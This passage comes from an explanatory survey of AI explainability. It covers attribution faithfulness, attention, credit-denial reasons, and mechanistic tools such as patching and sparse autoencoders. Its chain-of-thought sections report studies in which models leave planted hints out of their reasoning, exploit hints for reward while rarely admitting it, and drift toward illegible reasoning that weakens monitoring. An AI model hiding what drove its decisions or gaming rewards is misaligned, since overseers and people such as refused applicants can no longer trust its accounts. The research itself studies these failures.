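Newer tests look for patterns across many images or models. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) compares how different models rank the same image blocks across a whole dataset, and criticises inspecting one image at a time. *Hide and Seek* (2026) adds a coloured square to between 0% and 100% of each class's training images. As the square becomes a better clue, a network needs the real content of the images less, so a good explanation method should give that content less importance.

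None of these tests accounts for someone trying to mislead the user. *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution* (2025) notes that people can manipulate gradient-based attributions without changing a model's predictions.

### The dispute over attention

Many language networks calculate an attention weight for each word, which sets how much the word's internal representation contributes to the next step. The weights add up to 1, so they can look like a ready-made attribution.

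In 2019, Jain and Wallace argued against treating attention weights as explanations in *Attention is not Explanation*. They constructed attention weights that were very different from a network's original ones but left its predictions almost unchanged. *Same Function, Different Gradients* (2026) concludes from this that a model's behaviour may not determine an internal quantity that people read as an explanation. Wiegreffe and Pinter replied to Jain and Wallace in 2019 with *Attention is not not Explanation*. They argued that whether attention is an explanation depends on what one means by the word, and that a test has to take the whole model into account.

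Both sides have a point because they tested different claims. Two programs can calculate the same loan score by different steps, and a description of one isn't false just because the other exists. Similarly, alternative weights don't show that the actual weights played no part in the calculation. But they do make high weights on certain words weaker evidence that the prediction depended on those words.

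Zhou and colleagues tested that second claim by giving beer reviews random labels, then changing every "a", "an" and "the" to "the" in reviews labelled positive and to "a" in those labelled negative. The network classified over 97% of the reviews correctly, which it could do only by using these articles. The articles made up 7.9% of the text and received 8.6% of the attention. Over eleven training runs, their share of the attention averaged 10.3%.

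The network could do this because it had already mixed information from neighbouring words before it calculated the weights. A high weight on "beer" could therefore carry information about the word "the" before it. Zhou and colleagues think this settles the question for their altered reviews. For ordinary text, where nobody knows the right answer, they recommend that researchers first test any new measure on a model whose reasons they know.

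### When the methods disagree, and the measures do too

In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2024), Krishna and colleagues found that popular explanation methods often disagreed about the same prediction, and that practitioners who faced these conflicts often used rules of thumb to choose between the methods.

Researchers measure faithfulness in several ways, so there is no single score for choosing the best method. Shanklin and colleagues compare three common measures. In each, s(x) is the model's score for the prediction on input x. A rationale is a set of inputs that someone has picked out as important.

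- **Infidelity** tests whether an attribution predicts the effect of changes to the input. If φ is the list of attributions and I is the amount subtracted from each input, the predicted fall in the score is φ · I. Infidelity is the average of (φ · I − [s(x) − s(x − I)])² over a chosen set of changes, and lower is better.
- **Sufficiency** tests whether the rationale is enough by itself. It equals s(x) minus the score when only the rationale remains, and lower is better.
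- **Comprehensiveness** tests whether the model needs the rationale. It equals s(x) minus the score when the rationale is gone, and higher is better.

Suppose the rationale for the earlier applicant, who has a steady job and a guarantor, is "the job". The OR rule requires at least one of the two, and the AND rule requires both.

| Rule | Score with both | Job only | Guarantor only | Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness |
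|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OR | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 (best) | 0 (worst) |
| AND | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 (worst) | 1 (best) |

Under OR, the job is sufficient but not comprehensive, and under AND, it is comprehensive but not sufficient. Both results are correct, but someone who is told only that "the job" was the reason can't tell whether the job was enough (OR) or whether the bank would have refused without it (AND).

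Infidelity depends on which changes people test. Under AND, the job and the guarantor each have a Shapley value of 0.5. If the test removes one at a time, the output falls by 1 each time, but the Shapley values predict a fall of 0.5, so their infidelity is 0.25. An attribution that gave each input 1 would have an infidelity of 0 on this test. If the test removes both together, the Shapley values correctly predict a fall of 1, while the other attribution predicts 2 and has an infidelity of 1.

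This can also happen with more than two inputs. Shanklin and colleagues constructed a model with four inputs and three attributions for the same prediction, and each of the three measures ranks a different attribution best.

A change in one of these measures can also be hard to interpret. In *SCM-based Fairness and Faithful Explainability for Legal Document Classification*, El Kacemi, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag (2026) trained a model on European Court of Human Rights judgments with a penalty meant to reduce stereotyping. The penalty didn't change the model's accuracy or make its predictions fairer, but the sufficiency of its SHAP explanations got worse in all five training runs. Pairing the words in the penalty at random had the same effect. El Kacemi and colleagues conclude that auditors can't use explanation quality as a stand-in for fairness. Sufficiency depends on how a model scores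 text with most of the words missing, so the penalty may have changed how the model handles fragments rather than how well SHAP describes the model.

### The choices inside a measure

Shanklin and colleagues argue that the measures disagree because "accurately reflects the model" is an incomplete requirement. An explanation can be accurate only about some definite claim, and a list of inputs or numbers doesn't fix what the claim is. They show that eight existing measures can all be written in the same form, with three choices to make:

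- Which comparisons to make. The test might remove the whole rationale, remove inputs one at a time, or add random noise.
- How to assess each comparison. Comprehensiveness counts a large fall in the score as good, whereas sufficiency counts a small one as good.
- How to combine the results. Most measures take an average, but one takes the correlation between the predicted and actual changes.

Seen this way, some measures are more similar than they look. For example, one popular test removes the highest-ranked regions of an image step by step and averages the fall in the score. It assesses and combines its results the same way comprehensiveness does, and differs only in the comparisons it makes.

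Shanklin and colleagues think that people have to justify each choice of measure by what the explanation is for. Researchers could look for the most precise measure if the measures were just imperfect ways to estimate the same quantity. The AND and OR example fits Shanklin and colleagues' view, since both measures were exact but measured different quantities.

However, their account covers only measures that compare a fixed model's scores for different inputs, so it leaves out remove-and-retrain, which changes the model. It also treats two models as the same if they always give the same scores, even if they reach those scores by different steps.

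### How a bank picks its reasons

Shanklin and colleagues apply their account to a procedure for choosing the reasons on a credit denial notice. Nair and colleagues, researchers at the American bank Wells Fargo, proposed it in 2022, and the bank later applied for a patent. The procedure has four steps:

1. Group related inputs into factors that an applicant would recognise, such as several measures of credit history.
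2. Choose a profile of an approved applicant as a reference.
3. Use Shapley values to divide the difference between the two scores among the factors.
4. Name the factors with the largest shares.

Shanklin and colleagues show that the bank's procedure, which doesn't mention faithfulness, ranks notices exactly as one measure of faithfulness would. The measure replaces groups of the applicant's factors with the reference's values, giving more weight to very small and very large groups. For each group, it records the fall in the applicant's risk score and the share of the notice's named factors that were in the group, then takes the correlation between the two across all the groups. For a fixed number of reasons, the bank's procedure picks the notice with the highest correlation.

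They find good grounds for using a reference close to the standard for approval. A notice explains why the bank refused an applicant instead of approving them, and one of the two methods in the official interpretation of the rules compares applicants with people who only just passed. Comparing applicants with such a reference also shows them where they fell short. Nair and colleagues' procedure allows this, but their illustration uses a profile at the favourable 75th percentile of every input, which could belong to someone far above the standard.

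How explanation methods should treat interacting factors remains an open question. Suppose having both a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit adds 4 to an applicant's risk score, but having only one of them adds nothing. Late payments add 3 and recent credit applications add 2.5, regardless of the other factors.

| Factor | Shapley share | Fall in risk if only this factor is corrected |
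|---|---|---|
| Short credit history | 2 | 4 |
| Heavy use of credit | 2 | 4 |
| Late payments | 3 | 3 |
| Recent credit applications | 2.5 | 2.5 |

A notice with two reasons would name late payments and recent applications, but correcting either of the other two factors would help the applicant more. If the figure for credit use was wrong, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it, even though these notices are meant partly to help people find errors.

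Ranking factors by the effect of correcting each one alone doesn't work in every case. If the penalty of 4 applied whenever either factor was present, correcting just one wouldn't change the score, and the notice might name neither. The rules don't decide between the two approaches. They require the principal reasons but don't define "principal" as the largest share of the difference in scores. Shanklin and colleagues don't propose a replacement, and they leave for later work whether the bank's ways of assessing and combining the comparisons are justified.

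The grouping in the first step also matters here. If the bank treated credit history and credit use as one factor, its Shapley share would be 4 and it would come first on the notice, even though the model and the applicant hadn't changed.

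## Does a language model's own account show how it reached its answer?

A bank that assessed loans with a language model could ask the model why it had refused an applicant instead of calculating Shapley values. The reply would be in fluent English and would probably mention income and debt, so almost any applicant could understand it. The question is whether it would be faithful to how the model reached the decision. Language models learn from huge amounts of human writing, including many reasons for refusing loans, so they can produce a convincing reason whether or not it affected the decision.

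A model's account could have caused its answer only if the model wrote the account first. Sun distinguishes free-text explanations from chain of thought, which a model writes before its answer. If a model outputs "refused" and then gives reasons, those reasons can't have caused the refusal, though they may still describe it correctly.

### Text that becomes an input

Each token a language model produces becomes part of its input for the next step. A single pass through the network can do only a limited amount of calculation (Hashim, 2026, *What’s neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*), so models write down intermediate results and use them in later passes.

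For the applicant who earns $30,000 and owes $40,000, a model that follows the bank's formula might write "3 × 3 = 9, 2 × 4 = 8, 9 − 8 = 1" and then refuse the loan, because 1 is below the cutoff of 8. By the time it subtracts, the 9 and the 8 are part of its input. If someone changed the written 9 to 19, a model that relied on the text would get 11 and approve the loan, while a model whose answer was fixed before it wrote anything would still refuse.

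Lanham and colleagues ran tests like this on Anthropic's Claude models in 2023, cutting the written reasoning short or inserting mistakes into it. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that the answers depended on that reasoning much more in some tasks than in others.

So a chain of thought can be part of the calculation, as text that the model generates and then takes as input. Whether people can read it is a question about readable inputs, like the earlier one about pixels and the unnamed x₁ and x₂. Developers adopted this loop so that models could reason for longer, and *What is neuralese and why is it bad?* (Linch, 2026) describes its benefit for safety as accidental.

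### Can people still read it?

In 2025, some models' written reasoning did seem to show how they reached their answers. In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) scored reasoning text on two scales. Legibility is whether the person who asked the question could follow the text. Coverage is whether the text contains all the reasoning that person would need to reach the answer. On hard questions that five models had answered correctly, average legibility ranged from 97.3% to 99.9% and average coverage from 95.3% to 99.4%. One model, DeepSeek-R1, occasionally switched to Chinese. Another language model graded the text, so the scores are only an estimate of what people could follow.

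Other models write much stranger text. Bronson Schoen of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation that works with OpenAI, reads reasoning that ordinary users don't see. *人类，越来越难理解AI* ("Humans find it ever harder to understand AI"; Techno 之王, 2026) summarises a podcast interview in which Schoen said that words such as "craft", "vantage", "illusions" and "marinade" became far more common during training than in normal English. Schoen estimated that these words had roughly their usual meaning a third of the time and an unclear meaning otherwise. In one case, "disclaimer illusions" appeared in the middle of a maths problem for no apparent reason. Schoen thinks this happens because nothing pushes reasoning text to stay close to standard English.

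A reader can see at once that x₁ needs a definition, but may not notice that "illusions" does.

People disagree about how typical this is. A commenter on the blog post *the unintelligibility is ours notes on chain of thought* argues that the published examples aren't one-in-a-thousand oddities, citing research in which "overshadow" appeared up to 60,000 times as often as in web text. This shows the words aren't isolated accidents, but a very rare word can become 60,000 times more common and still leave most sentences readable. In other tests the commenter cites, "Redwood" appeared at most 0.35 times per 1,000 tokens, or about once in 2,900.

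Google DeepMind's scores were probably high because the five models wrote more clearly, not because the grader overlooked such language. When Emmons and colleagues had a model rewrite good reasoning in various unreadable ways, including an imitation of the style that Schoen and colleagues had documented, legibility scores fell to about half or less. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) instead tests whether a reader can use the text, by giving a weaker model the beginning of a stronger model's reasoning and seeing whether it can successfully continue.

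Explanations that models write for users may be getting harder to read too. Thomas Hikaru Clark and colleagues found that AI text uses more of the grammatical constructions known to slow readers down (described in The Physics arXiv Blog, 2026, *AI writing has become harder to read. This is why*).

The text could also disappear if a model passed internal values instead of words from one step to the next. Emmons and colleagues list this among the changes that could end readable reasoning. In September 2026, Hashim discussed a news report that OpenAI had built its Astra model with a new architecture that could make its reasoning harder to monitor.

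### Planting a hint

Readable reasoning can still leave out whatever decided the answer. To test for this, researchers ask a model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a different answer. If the model switches to the hinted answer, they infer that the hint influenced it and check whether the reasoning mentions the hint. Like the watermarks that researchers planted in photographs, the hint gives them a known reason to look for in the explanation.

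Turpin and colleagues introduced this design in 2023. They biased prompts, for example by arranging the correct answers to sample questions in a pattern or attributing an answer to an expert. Young reports that the models' answers followed these cues, but the cues didn't appear in the models' reasoning.

In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic added six kinds of hint to exam questions and graduate-level science questions, then gave them to two models trained to reason at length before answering. When a hint changed the answer, the written reasoning mentioned it 25% of the time for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% of the time for DeepSeek-R1. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer, so the omissions don't seem to be due to lack of space. When further training taught models to exploit hints for reward, their reasoning mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

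Young repeated the experiment on 12 models whose parameters are public, using 498 questions and six similar kinds of hint. The models switched to the hinted answer 10,276 times, and their reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of those cases. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and had little to do with the size of the model. It also depended on the hint:

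| What Young added to the question | Acknowledged when it changed the answer |
|---|---|
| A claim that the model had chosen this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor's opinion | 53.9% |
| Data tags containing an answer key | 69.9% |
| The answer that an automated grader expected | 77.7% |
| An answer from unauthorised access to the answer key | 79.4% |

(The remaining hint, which moved the target answer to first place, changed too few answers to include.)

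DeepSeek-R1 scored 39% in the earlier experiment and 74.8% in Young's, so these results don't show that models became more faithful between 2025 and 2026. Young notes that the newer hints were more explicit, which may have raised the rate. The newest models Young tested date from the beginning of 2026, so the results also don't show how the strongest models of late 2026 would do.

The rate also depends on what counts as an acknowledgement. For the figures above, a language model judged whether the reasoning relied on the hint. A looser method, which began by searching for key phrases, gave 97.3% for the professor's opinion, compared with 53.9%. The reasoning apparently almost always mentioned the professor but treated the opinion as a reason for the answer only about half the time. Someone who read "the professor says B, but let me work it out" would reasonably conclude that the model had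 ignored the professor.

Models seem more likely to mention some influences than others. Young cites a study by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints on logic puzzles but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. So a high acknowledgment rate for one kind of hint doesn't guarantee a high rate for another.

Most users see the final answer but not the full reasoning. Young searched the reasoning texts and final answers for keywords related to the hint, and found them in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0% and zero. Young concludes that the models systematically suppress acknowledgement of the hint. A simpler explanation may be that the prompt told them to select exactly one answer, and a short reply has no room to describe how the model chose it. In either case, a user who reads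 only the reply usually won't learn about the hint.

Omissions also occur outside artificial tests with planted hints. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, looked for unexpected behaviour in responses to real users' prompts and edited the prompts to find the causes. In reasoning models, they found many cases where a reader couldn't easily predict the cause from the chain of thought, including some where the chain of thought was unfaithful.

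### Incomplete or unfaithful?

In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) reply that researchers who run hint experiments mistake incomplete explanations for unfaithful ones. A network does a vast amount of calculation in parallel, so any readable account must leave most of it out. Reasoning that doesn't mention the hint may still accurately describe other factors that influenced the answer.

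They first reproduced the usual result. In three small models, at least 80% of the reasoning texts did not mention a hint that had changed the answer. When they replaced each of these texts with three dots, more than 20% of the answers changed in many settings, and 60% changed in one setting, so those answers had depended on the text.

They also measured how much of a hint's influence passed through the reasoning. Let p(x, c) be the probability of the hinted answer when a model receives question x and reasoning c. Let xₕ be the question with the hint added, and cₕ the reasoning that the model wrote after receiving the hint. Averaged over many questions,

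direct effect = p(xₕ, c) − p(x, c)

indirect effect = p(x, cₕ) − p(x, c)

Suppose a model gives the hinted answer with probability 0.10 when there is no hint. Adding the hint but keeping the original reasoning raises the probability to 0.25, a direct effect of 0.15. Leaving out the hint but inserting the reasoning written with it raises the probability to 0.60, an indirect effect of 0.50. In this invented example, most of the hint's influence passes through the written reasoning, even if the reasoning never mentions the hint. Zaman and Srivastava found a clear indirect effect of the professor hint for all three models on all three sets of questions.

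This is good evidence that the written reasoning affected the answer, but much weaker evidence that it fully explains why the model gave that answer. Suppose a loan file contains a note that the branch manager dislikes the applicant. The note prompts the model to write three paragraphs about the applicant's unstable income, and those paragraphs lead it to refuse the loan. The applicant can read all three and still not find out about the note. American lenders must name the principal reasons for a refusal, so leaving out the note could break the rules even if every sentence about income was true.

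Zaman and Srivastava also let the models try again. With the professor hint, one model had close to a 90% chance of mentioning the hint at least once in 16 attempts, while the other two stayed below 50%. The researchers take the increase as a sign that the models often leave the hint out because they are compressing their reasoning. But if each attempt had only a 13% chance of mentioning the hint, 16 attempts would include at least one mention 89% of the time, and an applicant normally gets one explanation. More attempts made little difference for the other kinds of hint.

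The model that judged whether a text mentioned the hint was also unreliable. Only 36% of the mentions it reported were real, and it found 31% of all real mentions. Zaman and Srivastava repeated the three-dots test on texts with no hint-related words and reached the same conclusion, but the figures for repeated attempts still depend on that judge.

### When the model has to write out the steps

There is more reason to trust a model's chain of thought when the model can't solve the problem without it. Emmons and colleagues argue that if a task is too hard for a single pass, the intermediate steps have to appear in the chain of thought. Their high coverage scores on hard questions fit this argument. On easy tasks, the text may be a rationalisation unrelated to the real calculation.

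Coverage is limited evidence, though, because it measures whether a person could get from the text to the answer, not whether the model got there that way. Emmons and colleagues explicitly distinguish it from faithfulness. They also graded only correct answers, because including confused reasoning would have made it hard to separate a model's ability from its openness. That makes the results less useful to someone contesting a decision, who usually thinks it is wrong.

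The argument applies only to the difficult part of a task. A model doesn't need to write out any working to follow a hint, however hard the original question was, so high coverage on hard problems is compatible with low rates of acknowledging hints. A model might need to write out ten years of an applicant's income and debts to calculate a score, and then apply a stricter cutoff to people from one neighbourhood without mentioning it. The text would show the arithmetic faithfully but omit the decisive step.

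### Training models to describe themselves

If models don't reliably report what influenced them, perhaps developers can train them to. Belinda Li of MIT calls this approach introspective interpretability. Li (2026), in *Introspective Interpretability*, sets three conditions for it:

- Self-consistency: the model's descriptions of itself match its behaviour or its internals.
- Causality: a change in the behaviour changes the description, and vice versa.
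- Privileged access: the model describes itself better than another model could with the same training, computing power and access to its inputs and outputs.

For example, if a medical model changes its diagnosis to match a patient's suggestion, its explanation should include the suggestion's influence. If developers train the model to stop changing diagnoses this way, its explanation should change too.

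To train a model this way, researchers need correct answers to questions about it, and they get them by experiment. Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, used three kinds of question. One was how an answer would change without a hint, which they checked by removing the hint. Another was what would happen if they replaced an internal value. They might run a model on "Paris is the capital of", insert a value from "Rome is the capital of", and see whether the output changed from France to Italy. The third was what a learned feature responds to. The table shows how often an explainer's whole answer was right for the first two kinds of question about Qwen3-8B, a small open model:

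| Explainer | Removing a hint | Replacing an internal value |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 83.4% | 64.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained on the same task | 58.1% | 54.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 8.9% | 5.0% |

Training made a large difference, and the model explained itself better than the other model did. But this advantage may come from similarity rather than self-knowledge. When the task was to describe the learned features of Llama-3.1-8B, two closely related Llama models matched the reference descriptions about as well as Llama-3.1-8B did. Li and colleagues also find that explainers do better when their internals resemble those of the model they explain.

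Training a model to explain its behaviour can also change that behaviour, which would make the explanations it was trained on out of date. Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Introspective Coupling*, found that the model's explanations can still match its new behaviour. They trained a model on explanations of its original behaviour while penalising it for behaving differently, but its behaviour still shifted a little. Where the old and new behaviour differed, its explanations matched the new behaviour 79% of the time for hints, 82% for moral judgements of people's stories and 63% for refusals of requests.

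The explanations matched the old behaviour better without the penalty, but with it, internal changes that altered the model's answers also tended to alter its explanations in the same direction (a correlation of 0.89, compared with 0.53 without the penalty). This supports the causality condition, at least for narrow questions about one known cue.

Karvonen and colleagues tried more varied questions. In 26 of 30 attempts, one model wrongly said that the code randomNum(10, 2) returns numbers from 2 to 9, when it returns 2 to 11. When the researchers renamed the code's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the model made the mistake only once in 30 attempts. They trained models on thousands of results like this to predict whether an edit would change the models' own behaviour. The models improved on new cases, including planted hints, which the training hadn't covered.

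But this seems to have been ordinary prediction. When Karvonen and colleagues trained two models on the same data about one of them, the other predicted that model's behaviour as well as the model itself did. Models were also trained to give open-ended explanations, which helped weaker models predict the behaviour but misled stronger ones with confident, specific claims that were often wrong.

Evidence that models can introspect without special training is weaker still. In one experiment, models predicted labels that researchers had calculated from the models' internal values. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) showed that simple classifiers could predict these labels equally well from the input alone. In another experiment, models reported when researchers had tampered with their internals. Singh and colleagues added cases in which only the prompt was strange, and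 four models often reported tampering there too. The models may have detected that something was unusual without identifying the cause. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review, adds that models are no better at predicting their own sampling temperature, a setting that controls how random their output is, than at predicting another model's.

An accurate prediction of what would have changed the decision is just as useful to a refused applicant if it comes from another model without privileged access, and the bank can check the answer by rerunning the original model on an edited application. Karvonen and colleagues make the same point about their own tests. Self-reports would be most valuable where nobody can run that check, such as when researchers want to know whether a model behaved well because it internally detected that it was being tested. So far, researchers have measured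 the accuracy of self-reports only on questions they could answer in some other way.

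## Does looking inside the network settle what it computes?

Feature attributions and surrogates mostly relate a model's inputs to its outputs. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability look inside the network for what causes the output, and they test their explanations by changing something there and checking whether the output changes as they predicted.

### Matching the steps as well as the answer

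Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, define the field by four properties that its explanations must have:

- Model-level: they explain the network itself, not a larger system that adds tools, sampling or several models.
- Ontic: they refer to things that really exist in the network, not to convenient fictions.
- Causal-mechanistic: they go step by step from cause to effect, without gaps.
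- Falsifiable: an experiment could prove them wrong.

The first property excludes reading a chain of thought, because the chain of thought belongs to the system that feeds a model's text back to it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept this as a limitation, since people deal with whole systems. For example, a perfect account of a bank's language model might not explain a refusal that also depended on a database search and a second model.

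Some researchers argue that a network that does well on new cases must have learned some structure, and that this structure is itself an explanation of the network's answers. They call the ideal description of this structure the "ur-explanation". In their terms, an explanation is explanatorily faithful, over some range of data, to the extent that its intermediate values match the network's at every layer, whereas behavioural faithfulness requires only the same outputs.

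Suppose a program computes the bank's score as 0.5u + 2.5v, where u = a + b and v = a − b. The explanation "3a − 2b" is behaviourally faithful because it always gives the same score, but it is not explanatorily faithful because nothing in it corresponds to u or v.

All this is useful only if people can understand what they find. Ayonrinde and Jaburi use the term "Explanatory Optimism" for the hope that they can. In its strong form, this is the view that people could understand everything important to the behaviour of a suitable kind of intelligence, given enough time and good tools. The weak form replaces "everything" with "most things". People could learn some unfamiliar concepts, as the chess grandmasters seem to have done with AlphaZero's, but a network might also rely on "alien concepts" that nobody could grasp.

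Ayonrinde and Jaburi don't argue that the conjecture is true. They say only that mechanistic interpretability can't succeed without some version of it, and they leave others to define which intelligences it covers. Lillicrap and Kording suspect that networks are more like Go than tic-tac-toe, which would count against the conjecture, but neither side has proved its case.

### Replacing one internal value

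Finding information inside a network doesn't show that the network uses it. A researcher might read an applicant's postcode from the internals of a model whose score doesn't depend on postcodes. Ayonrinde and Jaburi, following earlier work by Jacqueline Harding, therefore set three conditions for saying that some internal values represent a property. The values must carry information about the property, the network must do worse without that information, and inserting the values from another input must be able to make the network mistake one case for the other.

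Activation patching is a common way to test the third condition:

1. Run the network on one input and record the output.
2. Run it on a second input and save the internal values.
3. Run the first input again, but overwrite one internal value with the saved one. The network calculates everything after that point as usual.
4. See whether the output moves towards the second input's output.

For example, an engineer could patch the program that uses u and v. The first applicant, with a = 5 and b = 2, scores 11, and the second, with a = 3 and b = 4, scores 1.

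| Change to the first applicant's run | u | v | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7 | 3 | 11 |
| Insert v from the second applicant | 7 | −1 | 1 |
| Insert u from the second applicant | 7 | 3 | 11 |
| Insert u from a third applicant, with a = 6 and b = 4 | 10 | 3 | 12.5 |

Patching u between the first two applicants makes no difference only because they happen to have the same u. The third applicant's u changes the score, so if the engineer had tested only the first pair, he or she would have wrongly concluded that v alone determines the score.

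Patching can also create states that the network would never reach on its own. An applicant who earns $10,000 and has no debts has u = 1. Inserting that value into the first applicant's run gives u = 1 and v = 3, which corresponds to an income of $20,000 and a debt of minus $10,000. The score is 8, which is enough for approval, even though no applicant could have a negative debt.

Researchers have disagreed about a similar problem in real networks. Makelov and colleagues warned in 2023 that an intervention can activate a dormant pathway, which the network doesn't normally use, and so mislead researchers about how it works. Wu and colleagues replied in 2024 that their explanations still let people predict and control the network. Both could be right, because a developer who wants to change an output may not care which pathway does it, but someone who wants to explain the network's original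 answer needs to know which pathway produced it.

### Second models built to be read

Patching requires choosing which part of the network to patch. Anthropic (2023) argued that neurons, the individual values computed inside a layer and the obvious choice for patching, aren't a natural unit for human understanding because many of them respond to mixtures of seemingly unrelated inputs. For example, one neuron in an image network responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons stores each concept as a combination of neurons and reuses neurons for unrelated concepts.

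A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that researchers train to undo this mixing. It takes a list of internal values x and converts it to a much longer list of feature strengths f, most of them zero. It then rebuilds an approximation x̂ of the original values from the few features that remain. In a basic version,

f = max(0, Wx + b)

x̂ = Df + c

and training minimises |x − x̂|² + λ · (sum of the strengths in f).

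W, b, D and c are parameters, and each column of D is the direction that one learned feature adds to the internal values. The first term penalises error and the second penalises using too many features. The researcher picks λ, which sets the balance between the two terms.

Suppose a layer has only two internal values, 3 and 4.2, and the autoencoder has three features with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). Here are two ways it could describe the layer:

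| Description | Rebuilt values | Squared error | Sum of strengths | Total if λ = 0.1 | Total if λ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 of the third feature | (3, 4) | 0.04 | 5 | 0.54 | 0.09 |
| 3 of the first and 4.2 of the second | (3, 4.2) | 0 | 7.2 | 0.72 | 0.072 |

The method picks the option with the lower total, so it finds one feature in the layer if λ is 0.1 and two different ones if λ is 0.01, even though the network is the same. Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that these tools always depend on theory, since using a sparse autoencoder means assuming that few features are active at once and that they add up linearly. *Understanding AI from the Inside* also notes the known problem that retraining from a different random start can give different features.

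The features in a replacement model imitate what a layer does rather than only rebuilding its values, so researchers can swap them in for parts of the network and trace how one feature affects the next. In 2025, Anthropic drew the results as attribution graphs. For a small 18-layer research model, Anthropic's best replacement predicted the same next token as the original about half the time. For the larger Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers said the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

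To make a graph match the original model exactly on one prompt, they added error terms for whatever the features had missed. They also copied the attention weights from the original run, so a graph can show what information moved from one word to another but not why the model attended to that word.

Sparse autoencoders and replacement models are therefore surrogates, and Rudin's worry about surrogates applies to them. They are better than the small tree an outsider offered in place of the bank's formula, because they imitate the network's internals as well as its outputs, and researchers can measure the error at each layer. But even when the average error is small, they can miss the one step that matters for a particular decision.

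### How a learned feature gets its name

A sparse autoencoder produces numbered features without names. Researchers usually name a feature by collecting the inputs that activate it most strongly and looking for what those inputs have in common, so the name depends on which inputs they collect.

Suppose an engineer finds v inside the bank's program and doesn't know that it is income minus debt. In a file of applicants without debts, the applicants with the highest v have the highest incomes, so the engineer calls it "income". In a file of teachers who all earn $50,000, the teachers with the highest v owe the least, so the engineer calls it "low debt". Both names are wrong because v depends on both income and debt, even though each name fits its file perfectly.

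In 2021, Bolukbasi and colleagues reported a case like this in the language model BERT. The sentences that most activated a neuron in one dataset suggested a clear concept, but those from another dataset suggested a different one. A name based on familiar text may therefore not fit the neuron's behavior on other text. This matters most when people want to predict what a model will do in unfamiliar situations, a purpose that *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) traces back to the field's early papers.

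The inputs that activate a feature can also fail to show what it does. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that is active for a prompt about a password-cracking tool and for another about the fourth Gospel. The prompts have nothing obvious in common, but in both cases the neuron makes the word "John" more likely in the output (the tool is called John the Ripper). An automated description of the neuron, based on when it activates, doesn't mention John.

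The inputs can make features look meaningful even when the network has learned nothing. In 2025, Heap and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on language models with random parameters and still obtained features that looked interpretable. This may be because text has structure that a random network largely preserves. For example, the word "debt" produces similar internal values each time it appears, so an autoencoder can find a "debt" feature that reflects only the input. Another possibility is that random networks create or amplify such structure themselves.

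Heap and colleagues accept that some features of trained models clearly come from learned computation, but they argue that the usual summary scores often fail to distinguish these features from artefacts. They want researchers to compare results from trained networks with results from random ones. Adebayo and colleagues recommended the same comparison for heat maps in 2018. A feature's readable name is evidence that an interpretation is plausible, but researchers need a test such as patching to find out whether the network uses what the name describes.

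### Many explanations that pass the same tests

Ayonrinde and Jaburi think such tests can lead to the truth. They borrow an argument from the philosophy of science, that the success of physics would be a miracle if its theories weren't at least roughly true. Similarly, they argue, if an explanation predicts a network's internal values well at every layer, and those values pass the tests for representation, it would be a remarkable coincidence for the explanation to be far from the ur-explanation. They also conclude that a network has only one ur-explanation.

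The coincidence would be less remarkable if many rival explanations could do equally well. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, counted the rivals in networks small enough to search. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. One of several ways to compute XOR is to check whether at least one input is 1 and whether both are, and answer yes if the first check succeeds and the second fails. Another is to check whether only the first input is 1 and whether only the second is, and answer yes if either check succeeds. When both inputs are 1, both checks succeed in the first method and fail in the second, so the two methods imply different activity inside the network.

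Méloux and colleagues searched in two ways. In the first, they looked for circuits, parts of the network that still give every correct answer when the rest is removed, and found 85. They then tried to interpret each neuron in a circuit as a logic gate, such as AND or OR, whose value fits the neuron's activity and follows from the gates before it. Each circuit had 535.8 valid interpretations on average, or about 45,500 in total.

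In the second search, they started with two candidate algorithms and looked for places in the network where the algorithms' intermediate steps might be. They tested each match with an interchange intervention, which means patching both the algorithm and the network to see whether they then give the same answer. They found 159 minimal matches with perfect scores, some for each algorithm.

As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. No network had exactly one. Networks that had to learn several logic gates at once had fewer interpretations, perhaps because less of the network was idle, but the decline levelled off after four gates.

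Méloux and colleagues found that choosing the simplest explanation didn't leave just one, and they ask why anyone should dismiss a completely different explanation because it uses one more neuron. They suggest requiring an explanation to account for all of the network's internal states and to justify anything it leaves out, or testing it against several criteria at once. Another option is to accept that there may be several good explanations and judge them by whether they help people predict and control the network.

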